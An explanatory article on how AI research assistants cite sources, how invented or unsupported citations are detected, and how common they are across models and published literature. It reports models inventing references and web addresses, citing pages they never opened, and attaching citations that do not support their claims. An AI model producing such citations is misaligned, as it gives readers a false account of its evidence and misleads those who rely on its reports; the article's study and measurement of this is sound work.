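# Enforcing citation requirements in AI research assistants

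## What is a cited report, and what must each citation do?

A cited report is a text that names, beside its factual statements, the sources that back them. Encyclopaedia articles and literature reviews have long taken this form. An AI research assistant produces one on request: it is a system, built on a language model, that searches the web or a document collection and then writes a report with citations. (A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text, one word-piece at a time.)

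A citation lets readers check a claim without trusting its author. But AI research assistants often cite sources that do not exist or do not support the claim. A *citation requirement* is a rule that a report's citations must satisfy, such as "every claim cites a retrieved page that supports it". A *claim* is one factual statement, small enough to be true or false by itself.

### From question to report

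Suppose a town councillor asks whether closing the streets outside schools to cars at drop-off time reduces injuries. The assistant starts by splitting the question into smaller ones: which towns have tried this, what they counted before and after, and whether the traffic moved to the next street. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, a survey of such systems, call this step query planning and note that some sub-questions can run in parallel while others have to wait for an earlier answer.

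Next, the assistant sends its queries to a search engine, which returns titles, web addresses and snippets (short extracts from the pages) for each one. The assistant may open some of these pages to read their full text, or work from the snippets alone. It takes notes as it goes, because a model can only process a limited amount of text at once. Then it drafts the report and attaches citations.

*Wyvern* (Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues, 2026) describes one pipeline in detail. The system writes 30 queries for a topic and takes the top three results for each. It converts the pages to plain text, has a language model score how complete each text looks on a 10-point scale, and discards any page that scores below 5. It also follows promising links and removes near-duplicates. One model then summarises each remaining document, others draft several outlines and merge them, and another writes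 the sections, adding citations as it writes. This last model works from the summaries and does not see the full pages.

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a system that adds citations only after the research is finished. A lead agent plans the work and assigns tasks to subagents, which search in parallel and return their findings. The lead agent combines these and decides whether to search further. A separate component, the CitationAgent, then goes through the documents and the report to find where citations belong. A sentence can therefore be in the draft for some time before it is matched to a particular source.

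### Citing from memory, from one search, or from many

Many assistants skip most of these steps. A language model without a search tool cites from memory. It has no document to copy from, so it generates a reference the same way it generates any other sentence.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a model receives passages from one round of search and answers from them. A *deep research agent* plans, searches and reads over many steps, using what it finds in one step to shape the next query. Usage is loose, and *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of such products, treats "generative search engines" and "deep research agents" as names for one class. Deep research agents also cite far more. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), the Gemini 2.5 Pro agent gave 113 web addresses per query and OpenAI's gave 41, while models with ordinary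 web search gave 3 to 24. The two agents together also invented a larger share of their addresses than those models did.

A model with a search tool can still give web addresses from memory. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that most of the addresses in these agents' answers came from the search results, but some came from what the model had learned in training.

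In an early experiment, a model's citations supported more of its statements when it received the sources before writing. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, had a ChatGPT model from March 2023 answer ambiguous factual questions in three ways. When the model received five Wikipedia passages at the start, the passages it cited fully supported 73.6% of its statements. The figure was 58.3% when the model searched while writing, and 26.7% when it answered from memory and a program then attached the most similar passage to each statement.

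The answers written from memory were almost as correct, containing 38.3% of the expected short answers, against 40.4% for those written with passages. Many of their sentences were true but resembled no passage in the collection, so the program had no good passage to attach. The 26.7% doesn't measure how well Anthropic's CitationAgent performs, since that tool also adds citations after the text is written but works on a report that earlier steps drafted from retrieved material. The 58.3% is also weak evidence about current deep research agents, because that 2023 model saw one passage at a time and lost it after the next step.

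### Five things a requirement can demand

"The report must have proper citations" is really several demands, and a report can meet some while failing others.

| Demand | Fault when it fails | What a check must look at |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim that needs a citation has one | Uncited claim | The report alone |
| The source exists | Invented citation | The web or a catalogue of publications |
| Its details are right (author, title, year, address) | Misdescribed source | The source itself or its catalogue record |
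| The assistant opened it | Unopened source | The evidence log |
| It supports the claim | Unsupported claim | The claim and the source's text, side by side |

The *evidence log* is the system's own record of which sources it opened and what text it received from them.

To apply the first demand, a developer must decide which claims need a citation. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) requires one for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. It exempts only things like a system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user. A developer could reasonably exempt common knowledge as well, but someone would then have to define what counts as common knowledge, and a program would have to apply that definition.

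An invented citation can look identical to a real source described wrongly. Suppose the councillor's report cites a 2021 study of school streets, and the reader can't find it. The study may never have existed, or it may have appeared in 2019 and the assistant got the year wrong. A wrong year wastes an hour of the reader's time, but if the study doesn't exist, the claim has lost its only support.

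Current systems most visibly fail the requirement to open the sources they cite. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) counted how many of its cited pages each system had opened across 65 research questions. GPT-5.6 Luna had opened 95 of 496 (19%), and none at all in 45 of its 65 reports. It worked mostly from snippets with a median length of 585 characters. Claude Sonnet 5 had opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). The prompt told both models to ground every claim in the web sources they retrieved but didn't tell them to open the pages, so they weren't disobeying it.

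The 2% figure for Sonnet 5 may understate how much text the model received, because Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form and the researchers could count only full-page fetches. The 74% figure for QUEST, an open research agent, overstates what the model writing the report received. QUEST visited that share of the pages it cited, but a second model read each page and passed on only an extract. Gemini Deep Research has no figure because the service returns only a report and its links. Anyone enforcing this demand has to define "opened", and the useful definition is probably that the relevant text reached the model that wrote the claim. An evidence log that stores only page addresses is not enough to verify this.

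A citation can fail the last requirement, that the cited page support the claim, even when the agent has opened the page. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, distinguish two kinds of failure, misattribution and fabrication, which need different repairs. In a misattribution, another document the agent retrieved supports the claim, so the system only has to change the citation. In a fabrication, nothing the agent retrieved supports the claim, so the system has to find new evidence or drop the claim.

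### What "supports" means

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines the test that most later work uses. A statement *s* is "Attributable to Identified Sources" if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the passage the system supplies.

Their running example is the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The cited passage gives his birth date (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968), but not his age. The claim still counts as supported because a reader can calculate his age from the two dates. A source can therefore support a claim it doesn't state, though two honest judges may disagree about how many steps of inference to allow.

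The example also shows why a checker cannot judge a sentence in isolation. "He was 25 years old" could be about anyone. Rashkin and colleagues judge the meaning the sentence has in its context, and a checker that pulls single sentences out of a report must first restore that context.

A claim can be attributable to its source and still be false. If the passage had the wrong birth date, a claim that repeated it would still count as attributable. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave source quality to other measures.

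### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu and colleagues turned this test into two scores for a whole answer. *Citation recall* is the share of claims that their cited sources support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that contribute to that support. The formulas below follow the version in ALCE, a benchmark that Gao and colleagues built around these scores.

Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the claims that need a citation, and let $C_i$ be the set of sources cited for claim $s_i$. Write $\phi(C, s) = 1$ if the sources in $C$, taken together, support $s$, and $0$ if they do not; an empty set supports nothing. Then

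$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi(C_i, s_i)$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{number of citations that contribute}}{\text{number of citations}}$$

A citation $c$ in $C_i$ contributes if $\phi(C_i, s_i) = 1$ and $c$ is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if it does not support the claim alone and the other citations manage without it:

$$\phi(\{c\}, s_i) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(C_i \setminus \{c\}, s_i) = 1$$

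Suppose a report makes four claims. Claim 1 cites source A, which supports it. Claim 2 cites sources B, C and E, but only B supports it. Claim 3 cites source D, which does not support it. Claim 4 cites nothing.

Claims 1 and 2 are supported, so recall is 2/4. Only two of the five citations, A and B, contribute, so precision is 2/5. C and E are irrelevant because B provides enough support without them, and D fails because claim 3 is unsupported.

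In the example, deleting C and E raises precision to 2/3 and leaves recall unchanged. Deleting claims 3 and 4 instead raises recall to 2/2, although the assistant has found nothing new. A system can raise recall by writing less or by copying. Gao and colleagues found that returning the top search result word for word, with a citation to itself, earns an almost perfect citation score. ALCE therefore also scores fluency and correctness.

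Claims 3 and 4 lower recall by the same amount, although one has a bad citation and the other has none. You also can't tell from the scores whether D is an invented citation or a real page about something else. This is tolerable for measuring a system, but repairing the report automatically requires knowing which of the five demands failed.

The two papers' rules give different results when each source supports only part of a claim. Suppose B supports half of claim 2, and C and E each support the other half. Liu and colleagues count all three as partial support, so precision becomes 4/5. The ALCE rule counts both C and E as irrelevant, because the claim is still fully supported if either one is removed, so precision stays at 2/5. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule overlooks partial support.

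Recall figures are also not comparable between papers that count different units. Both papers score whole sentences, while Motetti and colleagues split sentences into *atomic claims*, each with a single piece of information. If there is good evidence only for glass, "Cups can be made of glass or plastic" scores 0 out of 1 as a sentence and 1 out of 2 as atomic claims.

These scores were first used to audit Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to the four systems and had people judge the answers. On average, the citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. Precision was lower where people rated the answers as more helpful (a correlation of −0.96). The researchers guess that closely copying web pages made citations more accurate but answers less useful. ALCE,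 published a month later, made the measurement cheap enough to repeat by replacing the human judges with a model that tests whether one text implies another. The model's verdict matched the human one in 85.1% of recall judgments and 77.6% of precision judgments.

### Asking and enforcing

The simplest way to get citations is to ask for them in the prompt, the written instructions that a developer gives the model. The system prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training deep research agents, is an example. Each search result has an ID, and the model must wrap every claim in a tag that lists the IDs of its evidence. The prompt also includes the instruction "Use only returned snippets; never invent IDs."

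A sentence like that makes invented IDs less likely but doesn't catch the ones that still appear. Enforcement means running ordinary code after the model has written the report. The code reads the IDs from the tags and looks each one up in the evidence log. If an ID is missing from the log, the code holds the report back, so the bad ID does not reach the reader, whatever led the model to write it. The code then triggers a retry, usually with a description of the fault.

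Such guarantees are narrow. Anthropic's *Citations* documents a feature that turns the model's output into pointers to supplied documents, and says the citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". Anthropic also advises developers who use the feature to extract data to check that every extracted field has a value and at least one citation, because "The API doesn't guarantee either." So the feature rules out citations to documents that nobody supplied, but the developer's own code has to catch uncited claims.

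A lookup cannot settle whether a source supports a claim, because a person or a model has to read both. In Wyvern, a model compares each atomic claim with the summaries of its cited sources, and with their full text if the summaries don't seem to support it. Another model then rewrites or deletes the claims that fail. The code ensures that the first model checks every claim, but that model's verdict can be wrong.

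## How are invented sources detected, and how common are they?

An *existence check* tests whether a cited source is real and correctly identified. Nobody has to read the source, so a program can check thousands of citations at little cost. The check can mistakenly accept a faulty citation (a *false pass*) or reject a sound one (a *false alarm*).

The method for detecting an invented source depends on what the citation provides. Deep research agents mostly cite web addresses, which a program can try to open. Scholarly references give a title, authors, a year and a journal, so a program has to search a catalogue for a matching record.

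### Opening the address

Delip Rao, Eric Wong and Chris Callison-Burch describe urlhealth, a tool they built for web addresses, in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. The tool is 83 lines of Python and uses no language model.

Suppose the report on school streets cites a page on a town council's website. The tool requests the page, and the council's server returns a status code. A code of 200 means the page loaded, 404 means the server has no page at that address, 403 means the server blocked the tool from viewing the page, and 429 means the tool has sent too many requests.

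After a 404 error, the tool looks up the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive has a copy, the page once existed and the council has since moved or deleted it. If not, the address probably never existed.

| Server's reply | Copy in the archive | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Not looked up | Live |
| 404 | Yes | Dead |
| 404 | No | Likely invented |
| Any other code, or no connection | Not looked up | Unknown |

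In a set of answers from three models, 5,898 of 29,384 distinct addresses (20%) were labeled "unknown", and more than half of those had returned a 403 error.

Rao and colleagues used a broader rule than the tool's to calculate their published rates for whole systems. They searched the archive for every address that failed to load, except those that returned a 403. They therefore counted an address as likely invented if it timed out and had no archived copy, whereas the tool would label it unknown.

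### Blocked pages and missing copies

Many academic publishers block automated requests. Of the URLs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in answer to experts' questions, 17.0% returned a 403 error, mostly from publishers' sites such as ScienceDirect. A program that treats these URLs as dead will wrongly flag real journal articles. Rao and colleagues set them aside instead, but this approach will miss invented URLs on the same sites, because a server may return a 403 without checking whether the page exists.

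The researchers reopened 600 of the addresses labelled "unknown" in a real browser. 32% showed a readable page, 11% were dead, and 57% led to a paywall or some other barrier. Because the researchers count barriers as "not dead", they conclude that 99.7% of the addresses with a 403 are fine. But a barrier only shows that the site is running, not that it has the particular article. Only 15.9% of the addresses with a 403 led to a page that anyone could read.

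Gaps in the archive also cause false alarms. If a small charity's report was never archived and the charity's website later closed, the report's web address looks exactly like an invented one.

Link checks can just as easily pass invented sources. Some websites return a 200 status code even when a page doesn't exist and show their home page or an apology instead, so an invented address on such a site appears live. An invented reference can also include a working address that belongs to something else. Rao and colleagues mention an early case that Alkaissi and McFarlane documented in 2023. ChatGPT gave five medical references whose titles did not exist but whose identifiers led to real, unrelated papers, so a check that only opens the link would accept all five.

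Rao and colleagues call their rates conservative lower bounds. That is reasonable for the share of addresses that fail to load, since they excluded every page that returned a 403 error. It is less convincing for the invented share, because they count a real page that has disappeared as invented if the archive has no copy of it.

The measured failure rate can also depend heavily on how researchers treat a single website. Of the addresses GPT-5.1 gave, 18.2% were links to Reddit, which blocks rapid automated requests. The researchers tried some of the Reddit links by hand, found that they loaded, and counted all of them as live, which gave GPT-5.1 a failure rate of 8.5%. Counting them all as dead would have raised the rate to 26.7%.

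### Rates for ten systems

Rao and colleagues applied the broader rule to reports that ten systems had written for DRBench, a 2025 benchmark of 100 research questions in Chinese and English.

| System | Addresses | Failed to load | Failed, but archived | Likely invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
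| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with search | 296 | 7.4% | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

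The counts in the table add up to 23,269 addresses. The paper's abstract gives 53,090 for the same ten systems, but that figure may cover all 23 systems in the benchmark. The researchers left out the other thirteen because their data were missing or looked anomalous. These included three systems whose addresses were all classed as invented. The range of 3.0% to 13.3% therefore describes only the ten systems they kept.

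The two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of their addresses, against 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. Almost all of that gap comes from Gemini's agent, which supplied 11,309 of the 15,430 agent addresses and about nine in ten of the invented ones. The table doesn't support the conclusion that long research makes invention more likely, because OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5% of its addresses, a lower rate than six of the eight search models.

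The column of archived failures helps distinguish pages that have gone offline from addresses that were invented. A system that copies addresses from search results will sometimes copy one whose page has since gone offline, and the archive will often have a copy of that page. About 65% of the failed addresses from OpenAI's agent had archived copies. The four GPT models with search had none, which suggests that they were writing their bad addresses from memory. The numbers are small, though. GPT-4.1's 5.4% is about 18 addresses, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 7.7%.

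The same researchers also tested three models with search on 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields. The share of addresses that failed to load was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate was 4.0% in mathematics but 17.4% in medicine. These figures can't be compared with the "likely invented" column above, because they include real pages that have since disappeared and because the researchers took the addresses from each provider's record of its search results rather than from the text of the answers. A dead address in that record may be due more to an out-of-date search index than to the model.

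When models could call the urlhealth tool while writing, fewer than 1% of the URLs in their final output were confirmed failures.

### Matching a reference against catalogues

A reference without a web address needs a different test. For *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), Zhao, Tang and Qian had four language models write short academic paragraphs from memory, each with a reference list. They then used a program to check all 17,443 references.

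If the reference includes a DOI (a permanent identifier that publishers assign to an article), the program looks it up in Crossref, a register of such identifiers. It also searches for the title in Crossref and in Semantic Scholar, a catalogue of research papers, and takes up to five candidates from each. Every candidate receives a score for how closely it matches the reference:

$$s = 0.60\,t + 0.20\,a + 0.15\,y + 0.05\,v$$

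Here $t$ is the similarity of the two titles, from 0 to 1, and $a$ is the overlap between the authors' surnames. The year term $y$ is 1 if the years agree, 0.5 if they are one year apart and 0 otherwise, and $v$ is the similarity of the journal or conference names. The program labels the reference "existing" if the best score is 0.85 or more, "unresolved" if it is at least 0.60 but below 0.85, and "fabricated" if it is below 0.60 or there is no candidate.

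Suppose a model cites a real paper slightly carelessly. The title is off by a word (0.95), half of the surnames match (0.5), the year is right (1.0), and the journal's name is abbreviated (0.4). Then

$$s = 0.57 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.84$$

and the real paper stays unresolved by a hundredth of a point. If the journal's name had matched a little better, at 0.6, the reference would have passed.

An invented reference can fall in the same band. For example, a reference scores 0.75 if its title resembles a real one (0.75), one of its two surnames is correct (0.5), and its year and journal are right.

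Wrong details also lower the score very little. A reference with the right title, authors and journal but a year that is a decade out still reaches 0.85, so the program correctly reports that the source exists. A developer who also requires the details to be right needs to compare each field separately.

To validate the labels, the researchers looked up 100 of the references by hand in Google Scholar and DBLP, a computer science catalogue.

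| Program's label | Real | Not settled by hand either | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing (32) | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Unresolved (35) | 4 | 15 | 16 |
| Fabricated (33) | 2 | 2 | 29 |

The program and the human agreed on 75 of the 100 references. The program was most accurate when it labelled a reference "existing". None of those 32 references was invented, although a sample that small can't rule out a false-pass rate of up to about 9%. Two of the 33 it labelled "fabricated" were real papers. Catalogue gaps could explain such errors, since neither Crossref nor Semantic Scholar covers every preprint, workshop paper or regional journal.

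Developers must decide whether to accept references in the "unresolved" group. Nearly half of them were invented, but rejecting the whole group would also throw out real papers. Zhao, Tang and Qian recommend treating these references as high-risk and checking them by hand.

That choice also changes the headline figures. With an ordinary prompt, the program labelled 38% of Claude Sonnet's references existing, 16% fabricated and 46% unresolved. If the unresolved ones divide as they did in the hand-checked sample, the invented share rises from 16% to about 37%. The program labelled 24% of GPT-4o's references existing. For the two smaller open models, the figure was 7% for LLaMA 3.1-8B and 9% for Qwen 2.5-14B. The models had no search tool, and some prompt constraints made their results worse.

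Search tools don't remove the problem either, at least in medicine. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found invented references from every chat tool it tested except OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians. Repeating the prompt did little to change the rate of invented references.

### Requiring every detail to match

A stricter test treats a reference as faulty if any of its details is wrong. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with several language models and search tools. One model reads the reference list and splits each entry into title, authors, venue and identifier. The system then compares the entry with references it has already verified and accepts it at once if the two are similar enough. Otherwise it searches the web and opens the top results, and another model compares their details with the entry's. If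 they don't match, the system checks Google Scholar, publishers' pages and DOI records before it labels the reference fake.

The rules are strict about titles but allow for different forms of an author's name and for papers that appeared first as a preprint and later in a journal. The shortcut for familiar references may be a weak point, since a reference with one altered word could look very similar to the genuine one stored in the system.

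The researchers tested the system on two sets. For the first, they made 2,500 faulty references by altering real ones, for example by swapping a technical term in the title, adding an author who doesn't exist or changing the year, and mixed them with 3,586 sound references. The second set came from actual manuscripts and public records, with 467 faulty references and 2,889 sound ones. CiteAudit was right about 96.6% of the first set and 94.9% of the second. (Rao and colleagues quote 90% for real cases, probably from an earlier version of the paper.)

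Accuracy hides a lot here, because most of the references are sound. The two kinds of error are more informative:

| System | Altered set: faults caught | Altered set: false alarms | Real set: faults caught | Real set: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
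| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |

GPT-5.2 rejected none of the valid references in the first set but almost half of those in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern. Differences this large probably reflect how the models approached the task more than how well they can judge a reference. Shi, Sun and colleagues tested similar models through their web interfaces and found that the models did not reliably search even when told to. The comparison also favours CiteAudit somewhat, because its designers set the rule for what counts as fake. Under that rule, a tool is marked wrong if it accepts a reference that lists one wrong author for a real paper.

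CiteAudit's *precision*, the share of flagged references that are faulty, fell from 94.7% on the altered set to 74.9% on the real one. Most of the drop occurred because only 14% of the references in the real set were faulty, compared with 41% in the altered set. When there are fewer faults to find, the same rate of false alarms makes up a larger share of what the system flags. Even if its error rates had stayed the same, precision would have dropped to about 80%.

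False alarms matter a great deal when checking published papers, where faults are much rarer. If 100 out of 10,000 references were faulty, CiteAudit would catch 95 of them and raise about 510 false alarms, based on its error rates from the real set. About five out of six flags would be wrong. The tool would still be useful, because a person can check 605 references more easily than 10,000. But a rule that automatically deleted every flagged reference would mostly delete sound ones.

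### What reaches print

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues scanned 2.47 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and published the results as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, they checked 97.1 million references and flagged 4,046 as fabricated, in 2,810 papers. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title did not appear in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar.

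That is one reference in 24,000. A checker that wrongly flagged one sound reference in a thousand would have raised about 97,000 false alarms. dpa-AFX's *Study Finds Sharp Rise In Fake References In Medical Research Papers* (2026) gives the system's accuracy as 91%. This is probably the share of flagged references that were truly fabricated, since Practical Neurology notes that the validation estimated precision but not how many fabricated references the audit missed. It can't be the share of all references judged correctly, because the other 9% would be 8.7 million references.

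Fabricated references are becoming much more common. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one in 2,828 papers had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Most affected papers had one or two, but in one urology paper 18 of the 30 checked references were fabricated. Topaz and his colleagues suspect language models, but they do not rule out paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent papers) or changes in how databases index articles.

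A second audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used a different method and found far larger numbers. It covered 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four collections. Three of these, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, host preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical articles, and the audit used a 10% sample of it.

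The researchers searched for each reference's title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to set aside entries that weren't academic works and to clean up badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. A Google Scholar search reduced that share further. The remaining share had been fairly stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the researchers took the earlier level as the normal rate of bibliographic mistakes and failed matches. They count any excess over that rate as invented, without trying to decide whether any single reference was.

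By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. The researchers estimated 146,932 invented references for the whole of 2025 by assuming that the trend continued from August, when their counts stop, to December. Almost two thirds of the August excess came from PubMed Central, the collection they had only sampled.

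The two audits give very different rates for the same archive. Papers in the PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27% is roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. The *Lancet* audit found 51 per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025, less than a twentieth as many.

Part of the gap comes from differences in which references each audit could check. The *Lancet* audit kept only references with a PubMed identifier. An article that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so the audit included an invented reference only if it carried another paper's identifier. This filter must have removed many invented references before the check began, so 4,046 is an undercount.

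The larger estimate could instead be too high, because anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate it. Some evidence suggests that language models are behind most of the rise. The arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing also have more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same holds for individual papers. This evidence supports language models as the cause more strongly than it supports the exact estimate.

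Both audits found invented references spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. If one reference in a list of 50 is invented, an editor who spot-checks five has a one-in-ten chance of finding it. The names in a reference offer little help, because the real researchers credited in invented references tend to be productive and highly cited.

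Moderators and journals miss most invented references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, whose job is not to audit reference lists. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the versions published in journals, and 85.3% of those references remained. Topaz told CBS News, in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, that an AI app he was using to polish a paper had inserted a fake reference, which passed several rounds of review before an editor noticed it.

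Researchers who work on language models also cite invented sources. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference. Half of those nearly 300 papers came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025.

GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, has reported 100 invented references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference. GPTZero raised false alarms in the CiteAudit test, so its list is only as reliable as the hand-checking behind it. Ansari (2026), as summarised by Rao and colleagues, sorted 100 fabricated references from NeurIPS 2025 papers by hand. Two thirds were entirely invented, and 27 mixed real details with false ones. A title search can miss the mixed cases because the title may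 be real.

Invented references also damage the catalogues that existence checks rely on. Google Scholar creates an entry for a work when other papers cite it, even if it has no copy of the work, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues found a growing number of such entries that lead to no real publication. Their program accepts a reference if Google Scholar shows the same title cited in several papers, so an invented title will pass if enough authors copy it. A checker can reduce this risk by requiring a record from the publisher or a DOI register, but it will then wrongly flag more real works that are older or obscure.

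### Penalties

Courts have sanctioned lawyers for invented references, including a New York attorney whose brief in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. The Decoder reports that arXiv now threatens authors with a one-year ban for unchecked language-model output in their manuscripts, including invented references. A paper with co-authors from Tsinghua University was withdrawn from the machine learning conference ICLR after reviewers found AI-generated references in it, and a professor at the University of Hong Kong resigned as associate dean after a similar scandal.

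Universities have a harder time fitting invented citations into their rules, which usually define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* rules out plagiarism, since an invented reference takes nobody's work. Fabrication and falsification normally concern data, which citations usually aren't, but the article argues that they can be when they function as data in a paper. A natural example would be a review that counts the studies on each side of a question, because one invented study changes the result.

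Journals have been slower to act. When Topaz and his colleagues finished their audit, the publishers of 98.4% of the affected papers had taken no action.

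## How often do real sources fail to support the claims attached to them?

A citation can point to a real source that doesn't support the claim attached to it. A *support check* tests for this. People are too slow to check thousands of citations, so most recent studies use a *judge model*, a language model instructed to grade each citation. The share of citations that pass ranges from 5% to 94%. Some of that range comes from real differences between systems, but much of it comes from how the researchers count.

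### Three scores for each citation

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents on 130 questions from two public benchmarks. A program split each report into sentences, matched the sentences to their citations and fetched the cited pages. Each citation received three scores, for whether the link works, whether the page is about the same topic as the sentence, and whether the page supports the sentence's facts, including its numbers and dates. A judge model assigned the last two scores.

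Suppose the councillor's report says that injuries near schools fell by 23% in a year, and cites a council's evaluation. The citation gets the first point if the page loads, the second if the page discusses school streets, and the third only if the page supports the 23% figure.

| Model | Questions that produced a cited report | Link works | Relevant page | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
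| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
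| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159 checks, and nearly all the pages it cited were on topic, yet fewer than half of its citations supported the facts beside them. Claude Opus 4.5 had slightly more dead links, but its citations supported the facts much more often. Readers can't detect this difference by clicking a few links to see whether they open. Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 22.6 points below Opus 4.5.

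Onweller and colleagues suggest that models cite less accurately when they cite more. GPT-5 Mini produced the most cited statements (1,272) and had the lowest score of any model from the three big providers. But the pattern comes from comparing only three companies, and it has exceptions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower than GPT-5.2.

The sample may also be smaller than 130 questions. Success rates of 83.3% and 16.7% aren't possible with 130 questions, but they match 25 out of 30 and 5 out of 30. If each model received only 30 questions, Pixtral Large's scores come from five reports.

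### More searching, fewer supported facts

The same researchers then limited how many tool calls (single actions such as a search) two of the models could make. They tested seven limits and scored the resulting reports in the same way.

| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4: facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6: facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
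| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4 fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 80% to 58%. Scores for working links and relevant pages were at least 92% at every level. GPT-5.4's score fell mostly between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150, and changed fairly little in between.

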